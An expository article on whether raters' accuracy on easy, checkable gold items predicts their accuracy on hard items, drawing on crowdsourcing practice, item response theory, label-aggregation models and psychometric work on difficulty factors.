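# Whether rater accuracy on easy, checkable items predicts accuracy on hard items

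## What is a rater qualification test, and what is it supposed to predict?

A rater is a person who labels items or judges which of several outputs is better. The items might be photographs that a website's owner wants to screen for offensive content, tweets whose tone an airline wants to track, or pairs of answers from an AI system. Companies and researchers buy these judgements in large numbers to train and evaluate machine-learning models. Much of the work has gone through crowdsourcing platforms, which are websites where a requester (the person or firm that wants the labels) posts a task and strangers do it for a small payment per item.

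Requesters seldom know which raters are good. Past records would help, but Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, point out that such records are hard to keep for anonymous workers, and that a worker's earlier tasks may be very different from the present one. So requesters test raters with gold items, which are items whose correct answers the requester knows in advance. Platforms also call these test questions, control items or honey pots. A qualification test is a set of gold items that a rater must pass before getting any work. Most items in these tests are easy, but the requester would also like to know how raters will do on the later work, which may include items whose answers nobody can readily check.

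### Admitting and removing raters

Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson for requesters on a large labelling platform, describes a typical procedure. The requester writes the gold items, with their answers, and chooses a minimum accuracy. A new rater first takes a quiz made up entirely of gold items. Raters who pass move on to pages of five to ten items, and each page contains another gold item that the rater can't identify. A wrong answer on that item lowers the rater's running score. If the score falls below the minimum, the platform removes the rater, discards their judgements and replaces them with those of a rater who has stayed above the minimum.

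Amazon Mechanical Turk, long the best-known marketplace for such work, offered requesters similar tools until it closed on September 30, 2026. In one example from its *Review Policy Use Cases*, a worker screens 20 photographs, five of which have known answers. The requester uses the worker's other fifteen answers only if at least four of those five are right. Otherwise the batch goes to another worker, up to a maximum of three workers.

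Liu and colleagues study a gentler use of gold, in which the requester keeps everybody and adjusts their answers. Suppose raters are estimating quantities such as prices or point spreads. In the simplest version of the model, rater *j*'s answer to item *i* is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \xi_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true value, $b_j$ is that rater's habitual bias and $\xi_{ij}$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The requester estimates $b_j$ from the gold items, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages over raters. With *r* raters per item and *k* gold items per rater, the expected squared error comes to

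$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With one gold item per rater, the requester's error is therefore twice what it would be if every bias were known, while with ten it is only a tenth higher. But each gold item takes time that the rater could spend on real work. To balance the two, Liu and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the number of gold items be about the square root of the number of items each person answers, or about ten for someone who answers a hundred.

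The equation has no term for item difficulty, so it applies each rater's $b_j$ from the gold items to all of that rater's other work. This assumption is reasonable when the gold items and the other work are alike, but it is in doubt when the gold items are easy and the other work is hard.

### Why gold items tend to be easy

An easy item is one that most raters in a stated population get right, and a hard item is one that few of them get right. The population has to be stated because a chest X-ray that is hard for laypeople may be easy for radiologists. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors who set multiple-choice exams, counts an item as easy when at least 85% of students answer it correctly and as hard when 50% or fewer do, though it describes these cut-offs as arbitrary. When raters choose between two AI outputs, random guessing gets 50%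 right on average, so if a population scores well below that, something about the item is misleading people.

Gold items can be hard, but practical constraints favor easy ones, partly because someone has to know the answer. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that requesters typically turn to crowds for problems whose true answers are hard to obtain. A requester can pay an expert to supply some answers, but gold probably comes more often from items the requester's own staff can answer confidently, which leaves out the items that stump them.

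A gold item also needs an answer that can be defended when raters dispute it. On Appen's platform, raters can contest a gold item as unfair or incorrect, and the platform automatically pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its gold items. According to Appen's guide to test questions in Quality Flow, one of its products, requesters can edit or disable items that turn out to be too ambiguous to be a fair test. A Google patent filing, *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, describes software that picks gold items based on workers' responses and drops those that are too subjective.

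Reviewing test questions that many raters miss is sensible, because the answer key may be wrong. Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* shows a tweet that every rater correctly marked as negative but the key wrongly listed as neutral. However, a correctly keyed hard item also produces a high miss rate, especially when most people make the same mistake. When people miss a gold item whose key is right, Appen advises clarifying the instructions, rephrasing the question and giving better examples, which will often make the item easier.

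A qualification test should also be fair to raters, who lose work when they fail. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells requesters that gold items should be hard enough to test performance "but easy enough for those who are following the job instructions". Every gold item should come with a written explanation of the correct answer that refers to the instructions. When the judgement is partly subjective, the requester can accept several answers. In Appen's example, a rater can pass by marking a tweet as either "Slightly Positive" or "Highly Positive".

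This standard works well for rating tweets, because nearly all the skill required is following the instructions. It works less well when a rater can follow the instructions perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a rater can easily understand "Choose the proof that contains no error" but may find the task very hard. A gold item that anyone who follows the instructions can pass doesn't test the skill that separates raters on that task. Accepting neighbouring answers may be fair, but it also excuses mistakes on exactly the distinctions that are difficult.

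However, Appen also wants gold items to be indistinguishable from the rest of the data, and recommends 50 to 100 of them per job. In Quality Flow, they always come from the project's own dataset. A gold set that mirrored the data would include its share of hard items, but in practice it can only include items for which someone could write down an answer and defend it.

### What a pass might show

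At a minimum, a pass suggests that the rater is paying attention and has understood the instructions. Easy gold items test this well. Mechanical Turk's rule requires at least four right answers out of five. If we assume for simplicity that each photograph has two possible answers, someone who clicks at random will pass about 19% of the time. A rater with about 95% accuracy on such photographs will pass 98% of the time, and one with only 80% accuracy will pass 74% of the time. The rule therefore removes most random clickers but lets through most mediocre raters.

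Gold items can also keep people attentive and teach them the job, though these benefits have little to do with prediction. Hettiachchi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw a box around every face in a photograph, and tried five standard ways of improving the results, including bonuses, payment per face and splitting the task into parts. Only visible gold helped, where raters learn during the work whether they answered a gold item correctly. A refined version raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over the baseline.

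A requester who has hard items to label usually wants a pass to show more than attentiveness. The requester may want rank prediction, which uses easy items to tell which raters will be better than others on hard items, or level prediction, which uses them to tell how accurate a rater will be on hard items. People switch between these two aims without noticing, but a test can succeed at one and fail completely at the other. Three invented raters illustrate the difference.

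| Rater | Correct on easy items | Correct on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% |
| B | 94% | 61% |
| C | 88% | 52% |

Rank carries over perfectly in this table. A requester who set the pass mark at 90% would keep A and B, drop C, and end up with the two better judges of hard items. Level does not carry over at all. Anyone who took A's 98% as a guide to the quality of A's hard labels would be badly wrong, since three in ten of them are mistaken. Now the same three people, with the same test scores, on a different kind of hard item:

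| Rater | Correct on easy items | Correct on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 54% |
| B | 94% | 49% |
| C | 88% | 62% |

Here neither carries over to the hard items. With the same pass mark, the two raters who are worst on hard items pass and the best one fails, so the hard labels are less accurate on average than they would have been with no test. The requester sees only the easy column, which is identical in both tables.

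A requester choosing among applicants only needs to predict how they rank, but one deciding whether the labels are good enough to use, or how many raters to put on each item, needs to predict the level of accuracy on hard items. The requester could work out that level from the test score if they knew how far accuracy usually drops between easy and hard items, but measuring the drop requires hard items with known answers.

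There is little doubt that accuracy drops on harder items, even in simple tasks. In the face-labelling experiment, the instructions and the pool of workers stayed the same, but the accuracy of the boxes and the share of faces found both fell steadily as the number of faces in a picture rose, up to a maximum of 14. A qualification test made of portraits would have greatly overstated how well the workers labelled crowds.

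It is less clear whether a test can predict how raters rank on hard items. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analysed data from a crowdsourcing platform and found that high-quality workers did significantly better than low-quality ones on relatively hard tasks, but that workers differed very little on relatively easy ones. So there is a real difference for a test to detect, but easy items barely show it. Item response theory makes this point exact, using models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties.

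Easy items can still separate strong raters from weak ones. According to the University of Washington guide, the ideal difficulty of a two-option question is 85% correct, because half of those who don't know the answer will guess correctly. A comparison of two outputs that 85% of raters get right is therefore easy by the guide's definition and close to the best available for telling those raters apart. An item that 99% get right separates them poorly and mainly checks whether they are paying attention.

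### The validity coefficient

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did, and industrial psychologists have a standard measure for it called the validity coefficient. This is the correlation between test scores and the later performance they are meant to predict, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In its 1999 guide to employment testing, the U.S. Department of Labor advises that a coefficient above .35 is very beneficial and one below .11 is unlikely to be useful. It adds that a single test rarely exceeds .40 because success in a job depends on so many things.

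More recent estimates look similar. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of .42 for structured interviews, .40 for tests of job knowledge, .33 for work samples (where the applicant does a piece of the job) and .31 for tests of general mental ability. The standard summary from 1998 gave .54 for work samples and .51 for general mental ability. Sackett and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a statistical correction that researchers had applied where it did not belong.

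Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at .40. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 63% of the time. That is useful to an employer hiring hundreds of people, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. A rater's qualification test is most like a work sample. Its correlation with performance might be higher than .33, because accuracy on a set of items can be measured more cleanly than performance in a whole job, or lower if the test items are much easier than the work.

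A validity coefficient measures how well a test ranks raters, not how accurate they are. In the first table above, the correlation between the two columns is .99, and it would still be .99 if every score in the hard column were 30 points lower. A requester could therefore have a test with an almost perfect validity coefficient even if every rater got most of the hard items wrong.

The Department of Labor's guide states that a test is valid for a specific purpose and group, so a test that predicts managers' performance may not predict clerks' performance. Similarly, a requester who finds that a quiz predicts accuracy on other easy items has validated it only for easy items. To validate it for hard items, the requester would have to compare quiz scores with accuracy on hard items, which requires someone to know the correct answers to those items.

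Raters can also be scored without known answers, by how often they agree with each other. Liu and colleagues report that reliability estimated from agreement can be almost as good as reliability estimated from the true answers. But such methods assume that the majority is right, and a hard item is by definition one that few raters get right. On hard items, they may therefore give high scores to raters who share a common mistake.

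### Outputs that raters cannot check

AI developers rely on raters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. A rater can check a summary of a short article by reading the article, but cannot easily check a long proof, a legal memorandum or several thousand lines of code. As models take on more of this harder work, it makes up a growing share of what developers want raters to judge.

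*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), which drew on interviews about how people design crowd tasks, reports that gold items may not be applicable to open-ended work such as writing, so the requester has to check the results by hand afterwards. If the requester can't judge the output either, the score on easy items may be the only evidence of a rater's accuracy. Adding raters won't necessarily solve this, because it tends to cancel out only their independent errors, not the ones they share. If most raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a larger panel will prefer it more reliably, and the model will learn to write fluent wrong answers.

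## When does test theory say that easy items predict hard ones?

Item response theory developed in educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare candidates who had answered different questions. Researchers can also use it to work out how well performance on easy items predicts performance on hard ones. If all the answers depend on a single ability, enough easy items will rank raters correctly, though that may take several hundred.

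### One ability, one order

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest model in 1960. It has one number for each person and one for each item. A rater of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $\theta - b$, and each item has one parameter, its difficulty $b$, so this is also called the one-parameter logistic model. (This $b$ is unrelated to the rater's bias in the earlier model of price estimates.) Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a rater whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the rater's ability is one point above the item's difficulty and 95% if it is three points above.

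If two raters have abilities of 2 and 1, $\theta - b$ is one point larger for the abler rater, whatever the value of $b$. Since $P$ rises with $\theta - b$, the abler rater has a better chance of a right answer on every item, easy or hard. The abler rater's odds of a right answer are always about 2.7 times the other rater's.

The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum added in 1968, gives each item a discrimination $a$ as well:

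$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Discrimination, $a$, is how sharply an item separates people of higher ability from people of lower ability. When $a = 2$, accuracy climbs from 27% to 73% over one point of ability, and when $a = 0.5$ the same climb takes four points. When items differ in discrimination, the one with lower discrimination can be harder for able raters but easier for weak raters, which is another reason to name the population when calling an item hard. A more able rater is still more likely to be right on every item, because $a$ is positive and doesn't vary between raters.

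The theory is much less useful for predicting a rater's accuracy on hard items than for ranking raters. A requester can rank raters without knowing the hard items' difficulty, $b$, but needs $b$ to predict each rater's accuracy and can't estimate it from scores on easy items.

All of this depends on there being a single $\theta$. If hard items require knowledge that easy ones don't, or contain traps that better raters fall into more often, the ranking of raters can differ between easy and hard items.

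### What a quiz of twenty easy items misses

Suppose raters choose between two answers. Someone with no idea will be right half the time, so the model needs a floor:

$$P = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

On one reading, the logistic function gives the probability that the rater knows the answer, and a rater who doesn't know it tosses a coin. Here are three raters on easy items with $b = -2$ and hard items with $b = 2$.

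| Rater's ability | Correct on easy items | Expected score on 20 easy items | Correct on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 94% | 18.8 | 56% |
| $\theta = 1$ | 98% | 19.5 | 63% |
| $\theta = 2$ | 99% | 19.8 | 75% |

If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, the same 80% as in the Mechanical Turk example, a pure guesser passes about 0.6% of the time. The weakest of the three raters passes 99.5% of the time, and the other two practically always pass. Like the Mechanical Turk rule, the quiz keeps out random clickers, but it is almost useless for choosing among these three raters. This is called a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the scores lose most of their information about who is better.

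The lost information is valuable. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote of nine raters at $\theta = 2$ gets a hard item right 95% of the time. Matching that accuracy takes about 190 raters at $\theta = 0$.

The requester could rank raters by score instead of using the pass mark. The next table shows the chance that the better rater of each pair ranks higher, with ties broken by a coin toss.

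| Pair of raters | Ranked by 20 easy items | Ranked by 20 hard items |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ | 70% | 68% |
| $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$ | 61% | 78% |
| $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 2$ | 79% | 90% |

So easy items do carry some information about rank, as the theory implies. They rank the two weaker raters as well as the hard items do, but they rank the two stronger raters only slightly better than chance, because those two tie 56% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would use some of this information, but it would still admit 29% of raters at $\theta = 0$ and exclude 17% of those at $\theta = 2$.

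Lengthening the quiz helps only slowly. For the expected gap between the two stronger raters to be twice its standard error, each would need to answer about 590 easy items or about 126 hard ones. Few qualification tests are nearly that long. A requester who keeps mixing gold items into the work could collect 590 answers from a long-serving rater, but by then the rater would have done most of the job.

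### Item information

Psychometricians measure how much an item reveals about a person's ability by its information. In the two-parameter model this is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information across items. $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, so an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the rater's ability. With $a = 1$, a matched item has information of 0.25. An item three points below the rater's ability has $P = 0.953$ and information of 0.045, so it takes about 5.5 such items to equal one matched item. At four points below, it takes about 14.

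Higher discrimination can make up for some of this. Doubling $a$ quadruples the information from an item matched to the rater's ability, because $a$ is squared in the formula. But for an item far below the rater's ability, raising $a$ also pushes $P$ closer to 1, and past a certain point further increases make the item less informative about that rater.

On two-choice items, a rater can get the right answer by luck, which makes very hard items noisy. The most informative item is therefore one that the rater gets right about 81% of the time, close to the 85% that the University of Washington guide recommends. In the example above, one hard item gives as much information about the rater at $\theta = 2$ as nine or ten easy ones. For the rater at $\theta = 0$, one easy item gives more information than four hard ones.

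Easy gold is therefore better than hard gold for screening out the weakest raters. Using the same easy quiz to decide whom to trust with hard work is a mistake, because that decision calls for hard gold.

### Attenuation

Short, easy quizzes also make the relationship between easy and hard performance look weaker than it is. Any score is partly luck. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between people, and the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how unreliability pulls a correlation towards zero:

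$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. Statisticians call the effect attenuation.

The example shows how strong it can be. Take a pool made up in equal parts of raters at 0, 1 and 2, and give each of them 20 easy items and 20 hard ones. Their true accuracies on the two kinds of item correlate at .94. (The figure falls short of 1 only because the relationship between them is curved.) But the easy scores have a reliability of just .24, since nearly everyone is at the ceiling, and the hard scores have a reliability of .36, since there is so much guessing. The observed correlation comes to

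$$.94 \times \sqrt{.24 \times .36} \approx .27$$

In this pool, judging easy and hard items takes the same skill, yet a researcher who found a correlation of .27 might well conclude that hard items take a different one. A low correlation between short tests is therefore weak evidence against the one-ability assumption, unless the researcher also reports how reliable the tests were.

Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$, which recovers the .94. This helps them judge whether the two kinds of item measure the same thing, but the requester has to select people with the quiz as it is. Luck in the hard scores doesn't matter for that purpose but luck in the quiz does, so the relevant correlation is $.94 \times \sqrt{.24}$, or about .45. It would be higher in a pool that still contained random clickers, because correlations fall when people's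 abilities vary less (range restriction).

### What label-aggregation models assume

Statistical models that combine several raters' labels for the same item make assumptions about how accuracy carries over from one item to another. The most widely used model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which estimates how often each clinician recorded a patient's details wrongly when nobody knew the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates each rater's error rates as if the guess were correct, uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

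Each rater in this model has a table of error rates, with one row for each true category. A dentist might miss 20% of cavities and wrongly report 5% of sound teeth as decayed. The model assumes that those rates apply to every cavity and every sound tooth, however hard the tooth is to judge. If that assumption held, raters would be as accurate on hard cavities as on easy ones, so the choice of gold items would hardly matter. A qualification test would predict both how raters rank on hard items and how accurate each of them is.

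Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty. In their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), a rater of ability $\alpha$ labels an item correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is positive and larger for easier items. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. A rater with a higher $\alpha$ stays ahead at every $\beta$, so GLAD also puts raters in one order.

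GLAD multiplies ability by easiness, whereas the logistic models subtract difficulty from ability. As Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, difficulty in GLAD therefore changes the slope of the curve without moving its midpoint. Under GLAD, the accuracy of good and bad raters alike approaches chance as items get harder, and if we calculate information as before, the most informative item is one that the rater gets right about 92% of the time. Fairly easy gold items would then be close to ideal, and only very easy ones would be a waste. How hard gold items should be depends partly on which model is closer to the truth.

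In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, 50 raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy. Good and bad raters got every easy image right, but on hard images the good ones were 95% accurate and the bad ones 54%. A qualification test made of the easy images would have given everybody full marks. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, which ignore difficulty, mislabelled 11.2% and 8.4% of the images, while GLAD, which accounts for it, mislabelled 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad as 25 to 1, but majority voting could only do this badly if the bad raters were the majority.) Unlike a test made only of easy images, GLAD could use the raters' answers to the hard ones.

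Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, keep the idea of a single order but drop the formulas. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that rater $i$ answers item $j$ correctly. Their model requires a higher-ranked rater's $Q_{ij}$ to be at least as large as a lower-ranked rater's on every item, and every rater's $Q_{ij}$ to be at least as large on an easier item as on a harder one. The accuracies can otherwise take any values from 50% to 100%. Dawid and Skene's model, in the simplified form with one accuracy per rater, is the special case where all items are equally difficult.

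This assumption of a single order of raters is the least that a qualification test needs to predict rank. Shah and colleagues study a requester who has tested the raters and knows their order, but doesn't know how accurate anyone is. The requester looks for a number $k$ such that the top $k$ raters lean clearly towards one answer on as many items as possible, then takes a majority vote of those $k$. If the single order holds and the test reveals it, no method can guarantee a smaller error, apart from logarithmic factors, even if it starts out knowing every rater's accuracy on every item.

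This guarantee is weaker for hard items, though. Shah and colleagues weight each mistake by how well the crowd can answer the item, so that questions nobody could get right don't count against a method. With the three raters in the example above, a wrong label on a hard item counts about an eighth as much as one on an easy item. This weighting makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it gives little weight to the errors that matter most to a requester who mainly wants correct labels on hard items.

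The model also assumes that raters do no worse than chance on any item. Shah and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that crowd workers at worst answer randomly. That is more plausible when the item is a blurred photograph than when it is a persuasive wrong argument.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Obtaining High-Quality Label by Distinguishing between Easy and Hard Items in Crowdsourcing*, accept that some workers in a crowd may be accurate on hard items, but consider it infeasible to identify them without prior knowledge of the crowd. Their method has the crowd label a sample of items, uses the workers' disagreement to identify which kinds of item are hard, and sends the remaining hard items to specialists or a more knowledgeable crowd.

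### Tests of the assumptions on real data

Researchers usually defend a model of rater error by showing that an algorithm built on it recovers more correct labels than other algorithms do. GLAD, for instance, matched expert judgements on 78% of 160 photographs of smiles, against 72% for majority voting. But an algorithm can do better for reasons that have little to do with its assumptions. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) looked for direct evidence about such assumptions in seven sets of crowd labels with known answers. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets and spotting a certain kind of bird in photographs.

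The study first tested the assumption that each worker has one fixed accuracy. If that were so, a worker would be equally accurate whether the right answer was "bird" or "no bird". The test measured the gap between each worker's accuracy on the two categories and took the median. Shuffling the true answers among the items 999 times then showed how large a gap chance would produce. The real median gap ranged from 7 percentage points for sentences from film reviews to 41 for the bird photographs, and in every data set it was larger than chance would easily explain. A single fixed accuracy is therefore implausible, even for simple tasks.

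Dawid and Skene's full model allows for such gaps, so Burrell and Schoenebeck also asked whether difficulty varies within a category. A one-parameter logistic model, fitted separately to each category, described four data sets best. Dawid and Skene's model described the other three best, which means that knowing more about an item than its category helped little in those sets. Adding a discrimination parameter for each item never improved the fit. In most of the data sets, the best workers were also not much more accurate than the typical one, so there was little difference for a test to detect. The clearest exception was the set of bird photographs, which had a distinct group of experts.

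Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, found stronger evidence for including item difficulty in the model. They compared seven models on about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had checked for decay, and on about 3,000 pairs of sentences for which nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether one implied the other. On both datasets, Dawid and Skene's model predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes, and the best predictions came from a two-parameter model that gave each rater separate abilities for positive and negative items. None of the models fitted the Mechanical Turk ratings well, perhaps because so many workers gave only a few ratings each and some were careless.

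The two teams drew their sentence pairs from the same 2008 source but reached different conclusions about them, with Burrell and Schoenebeck finding that Dawid and Skene's model fitted best. This may be partly because the teams tested predictions differently. Han and colleagues predicted one rating at a time, so they could estimate an item's difficulty from other workers' answers to it. Burrell and Schoenebeck held back whole items in cross-validation. This is closer to the position of a requester with a new item, who can't use a difficulty parameter that hasn't been estimated yet.

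Rater ability seems easier to estimate than item difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted logistic models to six sets of crowd labels twice, once with the true answers and once without. The two fits gave nearly the same estimates of rater ability in five of the six sets. Estimates of item difficulty were less consistent, and those of discrimination and guessing were even less so. A requester may therefore be able to rank raters without having any true answers. But the ranking is for the whole mix of items, and if most of them are easy, it mainly reflects performance on easy ones.

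These results suggest that a single ranking of raters may not hold across categories. The models that fit best give each rater two abilities, one for each category, and the better rater on one category can be the worse rater on the other. A gold set containing only obvious cavities would show which dentists notice decay, but not which of them see decay where there is none. A fairly simple fix is to include gold items from every category.

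These studies don't show whether the order of raters also changes between easy and hard items of the same category. Burrell and Schoenebeck assumed a single ability within each category because the standard checks for more than one require nearly everyone to answer nearly every item, and crowd workers typically answer only a small share of them.

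## Do hard items measure a different ability from easy ones?

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over whether the hard questions in a test draw on a different ability from the easy ones. The argument began with factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying abilities (factors) that could explain the correlations between items or short tests. If every item draws on the same ability, one factor should be enough. Some early analyses needed more than one, and the extra factors corresponded closely to item difficulty. Much of this pattern was a mathematical artefact, but probably not all of it.

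### Difficulty factors

In 1941 the psychologist J. P. Guilford analysed a pitch discrimination test in which listeners compared pairs of tones. The test had ten parts, with differences ranging from 30 cycles per second, the easiest, down to half a cycle. In the results quoted by Bond (1994) in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, one factor was strongest on the easiest comparisons, another on differences of 5 to 12 cycles, and a third on differences of 2 to 5. Guilford could not explain these factors but accepted the hypothesis that they were distinct abilities. Bond doubts that people have three separate hearing abilities within such a narrow range.

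A statistical explanation appeared the same year. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, argued that the further apart two items are in difficulty, the lower the highest correlation they can reach. Suppose that 95% of people pass an easy item and 30% pass a hard one, and that both items measure exactly the same ability, with no luck involved. Everyone who passes the hard item then passes the easy one too. Out of 1,000 people:

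| | Pass the hard item | Fail the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the easy item | 300 | 650 |
| Fail the easy item | 0 | 50 |

If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the correlation between the two items is

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_e)}{p_e(1-p_h)}} = \sqrt{\frac{.30 \times .05}{.95 \times .70}} \approx .15$$

where $p_e$ and $p_h$ are the shares of people who pass the easy and the hard item. Two items of equal difficulty could reach 1. The 650 people who pass only the easy item pull the correlation down, although they don't lack any second ability. They just have a middling amount of the only one there is.

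With two such easy items and two such hard ones, the easy items correlate with each other at 1, as do the hard ones, but each easy item correlates with each hard one at only .15. Principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, gives two components, which account for as much variance as 2.3 and 1.7 items. According to Hattie, in *Methodology Review* (1985), a common strategy is to keep every component that accounts for more variance than a single item. An analyst who followed it would report two abilities, although there is only one.

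### Removing the artefact

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, recommended using the tetrachoric correlation instead. It assumes that each right/wrong score depends on a hidden quantity that follows a bell curve, and that a person passes an item when this quantity exceeds a cut-off, which is low for an easy item and high for a hard one. The analyst then looks for the correlation between the two items' hidden quantities that would produce the observed counts. For the 1,000 people above, that correlation is 1, the correct value.

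The remedy is fragile when one of the items is very easy. With the same pass rates of 95% and 30%, different hidden correlations would give these results:

| Correlation between the hidden quantities | Right/wrong correlation | People per 1,000 who fail the easy item but pass the hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| .3 | .09 | 6 |
| .5 | .13 | 2 |
| .7 | .15 | 0.2 |
| 1 | .15 | 0 |

Moderately related abilities and identical ones look almost the same, differing by about two people in a thousand. If a couple of good raters misclick on the easy item, the estimate changes a lot.

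Guessing can also make one ability look like two. Suppose that on two-choice items 90% of raters know the answer to the easy one, 20% know the answer to the hard one, and the rest guess at random. If everyone who knows the hard answer also knows the easy one, there is still only one ability, yet the tetrachoric correlation between the two items is about .12. John Carroll pointed out this problem in 1945. According to Hattie, the psychometrician Frederic Lord later insisted that nobody should use tetrachoric correlations when people can guess.

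Item response theory deals with both problems more directly, because its models can include a floor for guessing and don't penalise two items for differing in difficulty. Bond prefers Rasch's one-parameter model because it constructs one variable that spans all levels of difficulty. This is a good reason to use the model, but evidence that there is only one ability has to come from how well the model fits the data, because a one-ability model will produce one ability whatever the data are like.

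The S-shaped curves of the logistic models also explain difficulty factors. As ability increases, scores on an easy test rise quickly among low-ability people and then flatten near the maximum. Scores on a hard test stay low and rise only among high-ability people. Ordinary factor analysis fits straight lines to these curves. The misfit bends in opposite directions for easy and hard tests, so it looks like a second factor.

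McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, developed this idea into a general method that allows curved relationships. A 1974 simulation by McDonald and Ahlawat showed that straight-line relationships produce no spurious factors, however much the items differ in difficulty, and that a factor can be correlated with difficulty without being spurious. Hattie concluded that psychologists should talk about factors due to nonlinearity rather than factors due to difficulty.

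### Evidence from Raven's matrices

Researchers have examined this question most closely in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a non-verbal reasoning test. Each item shows a grid of figures that follows one or more rules, and the person picks the missing figure from a set of options. The items become steadily harder.

McDonald analysed the answers of 390 Sydney schoolboys to 48 items, grouped into twelve short tests with average scores ranging from 3.7 out of 4 down to 0.3. A second factor had weights on the twelve tests that correlated at −.72 with the average scores, so most analysts would have recognised it as a difficulty factor. McDonald then plotted the boys' scores on the second factor against their scores on the first. The points clustered around a parabola, whereas two independent abilities would have given a shapeless cloud. The second factor was therefore partly a quadratic function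 of the first.

The curve explained only part of the second factor, however, accounting for 22% of the variance in the boys' scores on it. Some of the rest was measurement error, but some could have reflected a modest second ability, and McDonald also set aside a third factor. A smaller group of 93 university students showed curvature too, but it didn't correspond to difficulty. An analyst using the usual methods would probably have reported and named two abilities, which in McDonald's view would have been "quite wrong, from start to finish".

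An analysis of how people solve the items suggests instead that hard items do measure something different. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, recorded college students' eye movements, spoken reasoning and errors on the advanced version of the test. People can solve the first several practice problems by eye, for instance by continuing a line, but must work out abstract rules for most of the later ones. The team wrote two computer programs, one that performs like the median student and another that performs like one of the best. The better program can find more abstract kinds of rule and keep track of more goals at once. The weaker program lacks one kind of rule, in which a feature appears in exactly two of the three figures in a row, and problems that depend on this rule come only near the end of the test. Someone who never thinks of it can do well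 on the easy items but will get stuck on those later problems.

If hard items require people to keep track of more goals at once, people with better working memory should have their biggest advantage on those items. Several studies looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014), in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, suspected that those studies had measured working memory too crudely. They gave 126 volunteers four memory tasks instead of one, and the combined score correlated with the total Raven's score at .56, compared with about .33 in an earlier study. The correlation between working memory and success on individual items also rose with item difficulty.

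But a simulation by Little and colleagues makes this result hard to interpret. They gave each simulated person a memory score and a total Raven's score, then assigned correct answers to items based on that total and each item's pass rate. Nothing in the simulation linked memory specifically to hard items, yet memory still correlated more with harder items whenever it correlated highly with the total score. This is Ferguson's artefact again, because almost everyone passes the easy items and so no trait can correlate with them much. In the real data, a logistic model, which is less vulnerable to this artefact, also showed memory mattering more on later items. That could mean hard items make an extra demand, or only that they better distinguish people on the same ability.

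Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido (2019), in *Searching for G*, studied the last twelve items of the standard version and found that, when modelled appropriately, they essentially measure one thing. This is useful evidence that hard matrices measure a single ability, but the analysis included no easy items, so it can't show whether easy ones measure the same ability.

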